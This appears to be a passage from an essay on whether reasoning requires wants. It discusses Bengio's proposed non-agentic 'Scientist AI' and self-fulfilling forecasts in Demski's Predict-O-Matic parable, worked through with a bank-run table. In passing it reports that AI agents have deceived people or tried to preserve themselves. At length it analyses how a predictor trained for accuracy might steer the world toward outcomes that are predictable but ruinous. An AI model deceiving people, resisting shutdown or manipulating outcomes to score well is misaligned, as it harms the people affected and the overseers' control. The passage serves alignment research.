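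Neither version shows that factual beliefs rest on wants. If wants are predictions that don't change with the evidence, the woman's want for warmth is a belief that is false whenever she is cold, and it isn't used in the calculation that put the room at 15 °C. If her brain revised all its predictions to fit the evidence, it would reach the same figure. She would still know that the room was cold, although her brain would never make her put on a coat and she might not live long.

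The older version, however, leaves Wentworth with a problem. It requires people to expect a kinder world than the evidence supports, because otherwise they would not look for food. If it is true, someone who removed all wanting from their picture of the facts might end up like the man with the lawn mower.

### A machine that waits for questions

Engineers could try to build a thinker without wants. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. They offer it as an alternative to AI agents, systems that plan and pursue goals by themselves, because in some experiments such systems have deceived people or tried to preserve themselves.

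The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty, so the answers are probabilities. The system would not imitate people, because it might then copy their goals, and it would not try to please them. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, or as a guardrail for an agent. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action would do harm before the agent took it, and people would decide how much risk to allow. This resembles Jeffrey's arrangement, in which the scientist reports 0.7 and the skater decides whether to cross the ice.

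Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper presents a design, so it can't show that a very capable thinker could do without wants. Much simpler systems already work without them, such as the theorem prover that one of Jessica Taylor's readers offered as a thinker without norms.

Harder questions may be different, because the system has to choose what to work on next. Suppose a doctor asks it whether a new drug damages the liver. It could start with the drug's chemistry or with studies of similar drugs. A sensible design would use a rule such as "look first where you are likely to reduce your uncertainty most". That rule would guide the system's work much as an instrumental want to know the answer would guide a person's. If this counts as a want, then the system wants something whenever it is thinking hard.

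But wanting an answer is different from wanting a particular answer. Under the rule, the system looks for the most informative evidence, whether it shows that the drug is safe or dangerous. The want, if it is one, also comes from the doctor's question, much as the businessman's interest in winning tricks came from the people who asked him to play.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still change the world if people believe its answers. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores this through a story about a prediction system. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes its line, "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."

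Suppose the system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month, and savers react. If the forecast is below 20%, they leave their money in the bank, which then has a 2% chance of failing. If it is between 20% and 60%, some of them withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 40%. If it is above 60%, nearly all of them withdraw their money and the chance is 98%. Forecasts of 2%, 40% and 98% would therefore each turn out to be right, and the table shows the squared error that the system can expect for each.

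| Published forecast | What savers do | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave their money in | 2% | 0.02 |
| 40% | Some withdraw | 40% | 0.24 |
| 98% | Nearly all withdraw | 98% | 0.02 |

Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a calm month to a ruined bank, since both score 0.02. Near-certain ruin even scores better than the middle forecast, because it is easier to predict. In Demski's story, too, there is a danger that a system built for accuracy might nudge the world towards whatever is predictable, however horrible.

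For human beings, there is some truth in the idea that thinking depends on wants. *Controlled Optimism* cites William James's observation that the evidence for a belief sometimes becomes available only after a person has adopted it. Suppose a climber has to jump a crevasse. If he is confident, he will clear it nine times in ten, and if he expects to fall, only one time in ten. Either expectation would be accurate once he had it. Since the evidence doesn't favor either one, his wish to live seems a good reason to work up some confidence.

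This is the best example so far of a want that properly influences a belief, but the influence is limited. It depends on how confidence affects jumping, which the climber can't change by wishing. If the crevasse were thirty metres wide, he would fall whatever he believed. And the answers to most questions, such as how many eggs are in a fridge, don't depend on what anyone expects.

A machine could choose between the forecasts without wanting anything. It might start with a trial figure, work out what would happen if it published that figure, and use the result as its next trial. It would settle on 2% if it started at 10%, and on 98% if it started at 70%. So whether the bank survives could depend on a starting value that nobody thought about. The savers have good reason to care about that value, but the program would run the same way if nobody cared about it.

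The makers could also change the question the system answers. Stuart Armstrong has suggested training such a system only on occasions when nobody sees its answer, so that it learns to predict what would happen if the forecast stayed secret. It would then gain nothing by making its forecasts come true. But once people read a forecast, it may no longer be accurate.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggests that the danger may not arise by default. The system's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as itself, as a person might read a story without realising it was about them. But not recognising itself wouldn't completely protect it, a point Maxwell made in the title of his sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If the system had learned that savers follow the Predict-O-Matic's forecasts,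 it would have to guess the next forecast before it could predict what would happen to the bank, and a guess of either 2% or 98% would come true.

### Whose want is the training objective?

Engineers train a prediction system by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a penalty for error. This doesn't show that the system wants to be accurate, or that a Scientist AI would have even that one want from the start, because the penalty is initially something the engineers want to reduce. A thermometer maker adjusts the scale until the readings are right, and nobody thinks the thermometer wants to be right. Training can also leave a system with aims that differ from the training objective. For example, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people today don't want children.

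The bank example can be used to tell the difference. If the program that works by trial figures starts at 40%, it finds that publishing 40% would lead to a 40% chance of failure and stops there, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Another program might compare all the forecasts it could publish and pick one with the lowest expected penalty, which would be 2% or 98%. The second program treats the bank's fate as a means to a good score, so it is reasonable to say that it wants accuracy in the sense that a chess program wants to win. The first program fits its forecast to the world and doesn't try to fit the world to its forecast, so it has the direction of fit of a belief and nothing with the direction of fit of a want.

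The training method probably determines which kind of program the engineers get. If they use old records of banks, no forecast can change what happened, so a program gains nothing by seeking self-fulfilling forecasts. If they publish forecasts from many versions and keep the version with the best score, they may unintentionally select the second kind. The two kinds could behave identically for years, since they differ only where a forecast affects the outcome. Both would report the same chance of rain, for example.
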